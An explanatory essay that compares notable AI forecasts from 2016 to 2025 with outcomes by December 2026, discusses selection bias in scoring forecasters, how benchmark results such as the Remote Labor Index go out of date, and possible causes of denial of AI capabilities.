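SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI fixes real bugs in open-source software. Bryan Caplan is an economist at George Mason University who likes to bet on his opinions, and he made this bet after ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterms. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. The forecast about them comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and the Forecasting Research Institute published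 the one about the mathematical olympiad.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Hinton: "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Wrong; hospitals kept hiring radiologists |
| April 2019 | Musk: "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Wrong; Tesla opened a small service in 2025 |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning "is hitting a wall" | None | Wrong, if he meant that progress would stall |
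| 2022 | Gold-level AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad: 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| January 2023 | Caplan: no AI will get A's on five of six of his exams | January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on one in March 2023 |
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | About a year late at his own company |
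| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Missed; the best models scored about 75% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: an AI that outdoes the best human programmers | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| May 2025 | Amodei: unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent in one to five years | 2026–2030 | Not yet due; no sign of it by July 2026 |
| August 2025 | Newport: "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" | None | It got much better |
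| 2025 | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem: 60% chance (median expert) | 2040 | Happened in September 2026 |

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, choose which scans to do and take responsibility for the result. If hospitals had followed his advice, patients would have had too few radiologists.

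Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) uses a slightly different measure and puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's main codebase at over 80 percent. But Amodei's forecast was about code in general, which nobody has counted, and most companies adopted the tools later than Anthropic did. He also said that AI might write essentially all code within a year, which had not happened by March 2026. Still, he was closer to the truth than many people who laughed at the forecast in 2025.

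His forecast was easy to misunderstand, and listeners may have pictured programmers out of work. Instead, Anthropic's engineers now direct and check AI agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The *AI 2027* team now tries to forecast a much stricter milestone, the "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines as an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company can let AI write 90 percent of its code long before it would make that choice.

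The evidence so far is against a sudden collapse in jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, found no material rise in American unemployment from AI by July 2026. But Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. The public seems to expect a much milder effect than he does. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that when survey answers were fed into an economic model, the typical American's answers implied unemployment of around 5 percent in 2030.

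Sceptics had their own failures. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a 2022 article in *Nautilus*, Gary Marcus argued that systems built only from neural networks would remain unreliable at any size, and that engineers should combine them with explicit rules and symbols. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was more capable than its predecessors. Marcus has since said that he meant particular weaknesses, such as made-up facts. He has a point, since chatbots still make things up and some of AI's best mathematics relies on separate software that checks each proof. But the article's title encouraged readers to expect a general halt in progress, which did not happen.

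In August 2025, disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI had promoted heavily, led to talk that AI progress had reached a plateau. Cal Newport's article in *The New Yorker* was one of the more careful examples, and he had good reason to say that GPT-5 fell short of its publicity. But inferring that the whole field was slowing down was a mistake, because one company's product is a small sample and measurements over the following year showed rapid progress.

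The forecasting panels were too cautious about mathematics. The superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance, and although one such miss can't prove that they judged badly, it counts heavily against them. The median expert in 2025 thought it somewhat more likely than not that AI would help with a Millennium Prize problem within 15 years. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

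### What the table cannot prove

These eleven forecasts are a selection, so they can't show which camp forecasts best. Most are famous, and forecasts often become famous because they were bold or embarrassingly wrong. Suppose a booster and a sceptic each make 50 forecasts and get 30 right. If a critic remembers eight of the booster's mistakes and two of the sceptic's, the booster will seem to have been wrong four times as often, even though their records are the same.

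Scoring forecasts also puts people who make precise ones at a disadvantage. Amodei gave a number of months, so anyone can say that he was late. Marcus and Newport gave no date for when AI progress would stall, so they could always answer that it will happen a little later. The same is true of boosters who promise that AI will one day cure all disease, and of people who warn of extinction without giving a date.

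A forecasting tournament avoids some of this, because the organizers fix the questions in advance and everyone answers them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters make forecasts on 172 questions about AI and other threats to humanity. A fair assessment of those forecasters would count every question whose deadline has passed. The institute highlighted the olympiad because it was a surprise, so the olympiad forecast probably makes the forecasters' record look worse than it is.

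### How a fair summary went out of date

Statements about what AI can do now also go out of date, often without anyone noticing. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (October 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects. They bought finished work from professionals, including video games, architectural drawings and data analysis. Each of the 240 projects consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished product. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

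An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver a finished product. Trained evaluators compare the product with the professional's version and pass it if it meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". The best agent of October 2025 passed on about six projects, a rate of 2.5 percent.

"AI fails at nearly all freelance projects" was a fair summary of that result, but "AI fails at nearly all real work" overstated it. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve talking to people, and some programming that their evaluators could not easily judge. They also tested whether an agent could do a whole project alone, so the score did not measure how much time AI might save a human designer.

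Thirteen months later, both summaries were wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3 percent, which would be 95 of the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for scoring. That is about sixteen times the 2025 figure, so quoting the older figure without its date is now wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent. The best model still fails at most of these projects, and other leading models fail at about four out of five.

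The 2025 paper contained a hint that this could happen. The evaluators also compared AI products with each other and found that newer models were producing steadily better work, even though clients would have rejected almost all of it. Counting only the work that passes hides this progress. If a client accepts only work that scores at least 80 out of 100, a model that improves from 30 to 75 still passes nothing, but a small further improvement may make much of its work acceptable.

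The 41.3 percent score is for freelance projects, so it would be just as wrong to say that AI can now do 41.3 percent of jobs. The projects come from 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance website. Each has a clear brief, whereas an employee has to find out what the boss wants and remember it next month. The score also gives a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equal weight. Hong's trial at Epoch AI, which tested the strongest models, supports the same conclusion.

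### Denial of what AI can do

Capability denial is the belief that AI can do almost nothing, held even after AI has publicly shown that it can do much more. It differs from doubting a forecast because the evidence already exists. It also affects the debate over danger, since a person who thinks chatbots merely shuffle words has no reason to worry about what they might do next. The term can easily become another insult, so anyone who uses it should be able to name the ability in question and show a system using it.

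People who argue with sceptics attribute the scepticism partly to experience with weak tools. Many people know AI mainly from a free chatbot, the summaries above search results, or the mass-produced text and pictures known as slop, and have never given a leading system a substantial task. They may also try a model once, see it fail, and still judge AI by that failure a year later, after several better models have come out.

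Unreliable success makes this worse. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of task right 80 percent of the time. Someone who tries it five times has a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance of seeing at least one failure. If that failure is the story they tell their friends, most people who try the model will report that it doesn't work. An enthusiast who posts only the best of five attempts misleads others in the opposite direction, and nearly always has a success to post.

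Another proposed cause is the memory of cryptocurrency. Around 2021, investors and celebrities promised that it would transform money, art and the internet, and many people who believed them lost their savings. Some of the same investors then moved on to AI. It makes sense to trust them less, but their record doesn't show what AI can do. Unlike the prediction that digital tokens would replace banks, the claim that a model can find a fault in a program can be tested right away by giving it a program.

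Dislike may also lead some people to think AI is useless, although whether it is useful doesn't depend on whether they resent it. Illustrators who believe that companies trained AI on their work without permission have good reason to resent it, but a theft would be more serious if the stolen work had produced something valuable.

These explanations rest mostly on anecdotes, and Anthropic's survey gives a reason to doubt that denial is common among the public. Ordinary Americans and the company's staff gave similar answers about what AI can already do, and they should have disagreed sharply if denial were common. Denial may be more typical of people who argue about AI often and would be embarrassed to give up their position. Researchers could test this by asking commentators and the public the same questions about present abilities and checking both sets of answers against tests of the leading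 models.
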